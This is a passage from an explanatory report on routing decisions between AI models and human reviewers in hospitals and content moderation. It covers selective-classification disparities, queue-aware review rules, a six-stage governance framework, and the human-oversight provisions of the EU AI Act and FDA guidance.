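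Confidence thresholds tend to favour groups on which the model already does well. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rose, average accuracy on the answered cases improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy usually benefited much less. In a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, leaving half the cases unanswered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When models judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

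This happens because the models are often confidently wrong about the worst group. In one dataset, the model looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. These patients matter most, since they may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the models answered. In a routing system, people would handle the rest, so the worst group might still gain overall. But it would gain more if the rule sent people more of the models' errors on that group.

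Jones and colleagues also trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before applying a threshold. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for all groups. To train models this way, developers need to know which group each training case belongs to, and they often do not. The method also does not help in cases like the invented example above, where it was the clinicians who made more errors in the smaller group.

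### Queues and limited staff

The ideal rule sends a case to a person if the expected benefit of a review exceeds its burden, c. When staff are busy, each additional case delays others, so c rises with the length of the queue. Suppose reviewing one kind of scan prevents 0.32 errors on average and reviewing another prevents 0.10. If c is 0.05 on a quiet day, the hospital should send both kinds to people. If a long queue raises c to 0.20, the hospital should send only the first kind.

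Lykouris and Weng work out how an algorithm should make this adjustment. They note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically score how harmful each post is likely to be, remove posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep those that score below another, and send the rest to reviewers. Fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts when they are busy and too few when they have time.

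Some posts can be more valuable to review than posts closer to the borderline. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm each and the other half are worth 0.1 units each to their readers. Without review, whatever the algorithm does, it loses an average of 0.05 units per post compared with deciding every post correctly. In another type, 95% of posts are worth 1 unit each and 5% do 10 units of harm each. The algorithm should keep these posts because they do more good than harm on average, but it then loses an average of 0.5 units per post. Reviewing the second type is therefore ten times as valuable, although those posts are further from the borderline.

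Lykouris and Weng's method takes both problems into account:

1. For each type of post, estimate the loss per period if the algorithm decides alone, and multiply it by how long people will keep viewing the post.
2. Count the posts of the same type that are already waiting for review.
3. Send the post to a person if a weighted version of the loss is larger than the count.
4. When a reviewer is free, choose a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard that type is to review.

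The analysis compares each policy with a benchmark with the same limited staff. When the loss distributions are known, the method's average shortfall against this benchmark grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. For an algorithm working alone or a policy that relies only on people, the shortfall can grow at least in proportion to that time. In simulations, the method also did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

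The method assumes that reviewers are always right. A hospital would have to replace the loss in the first step with the expected benefit of a review, which may be negative. It would also have to decide whether to give patients less human attention on busy days or bring in more staff. It should record how busy reviewers were when the rule sent them each case. Otherwise, a change in the error rate among reviewed cases might only reflect a change in staffing.

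### Six stages of governance

Amoei and colleagues propose a governance model for keeping clinicians' and models' errors independent. It assigns an action to each of six stages.

| Stage | Action |
|---|---|
| Procurement | The buyer makes the purchase conditional on a signed account of how the model fails, access to its logs and the right to test it without affecting care. |
| Assurance before deployment | Evaluators run the paired audit on the hospital's own cases and decide whether to go ahead. |
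| Workflow design | Clinicians record their own judgement in every case before seeing the model's. |
| Targeted oversight | Reviewers check cases with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or an unusual presentation, instead of a fixed share of cases. |
| Continuous surveillance | The hospital repeats the paired counts on samples from practice and looks for a rise in shared errors or a fall in the clinician errors that the model catches. |
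| Accountability and update control | Named people can pause the model, and must order a new audit after any material change of version or sign of danger. |

Amoei and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and have not tested it in a working hospital. Its workflow stage requires a clinician to record a judgement in every case, so the clinician has to read every case. This conflicts with the kind of routing that saves the most time. The framework is therefore better suited to a model that gives a second opinion than to one that clears normal mammograms by itself.

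Oversight that checks only cases with warning signs would miss errors in the others. The surveillance stage can find those errors if its samples include cases that nobody flagged. The number of clinician errors that the model catches can fall simply because clinicians make fewer errors, so the hospital should report that number as a share of all clinician errors.

Amoei and colleagues expect repeated audits to be hardest where vendors update their models often. Hospitals could reduce the work by saving the cases, clinicians' answers and reference answers from the original audit. When only the model changes, evaluators can run the new version on the saved cases and recalculate the overlap without asking clinicians to reread them. Hospitals would have to withhold these cases from the vendor, which might otherwise train on them, and replace them as their patients and scanners change.

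### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These provisions let people correct a model, but they do not require anyone to check whether people do so.

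Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider two verifications disproportionate.

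Two verifiers may also provide less protection than expected, because the same false matches can fool both. Suppose one false match in ten is such a close look-alike that each verifier has a 50% chance of accepting it, and that verifiers always reject the other nine. One verifier would accept 5% of false matches. Two would both accept 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. In the Mayfield case, two more FBI examiners confirmed the first one's mistake. Article 14 does not specify whether verifiers may see the system's similarity score or each other's conclusions.

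The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, doubts that people are good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* reports her argument that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match what people do well, such as giving those affected a hearing. Her doubt is a reasonable general warning, but how well people check a model depends on the task. In the fact-checking study, people were more accurate than the model on the cases the rule sent them.

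The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that manufacturers report a device's performance by patient group, site and equipment, and describe any tools that users need to monitor it. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a device is on the market. The guidance would not be binding even in final form. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

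Manufacturers can also get some updates approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device does not require a new supplement to the device's application if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. A hospital therefore cannot rely on new FDA reviews to learn of every update that might invalidate its routing rule.

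None of these texts requires anyone to measure error overlap. Article 14 does not mention it, and the FDA's guidance documents make recommendations that are not legally binding. Amoei and colleagues write that the FDA's draft does not tell hospitals how to measure overlap before they start using a model, and that, to their knowledge, no current reporting standard for clinical AI requires this measurement. The FDA may still address overlap for newer systems. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.
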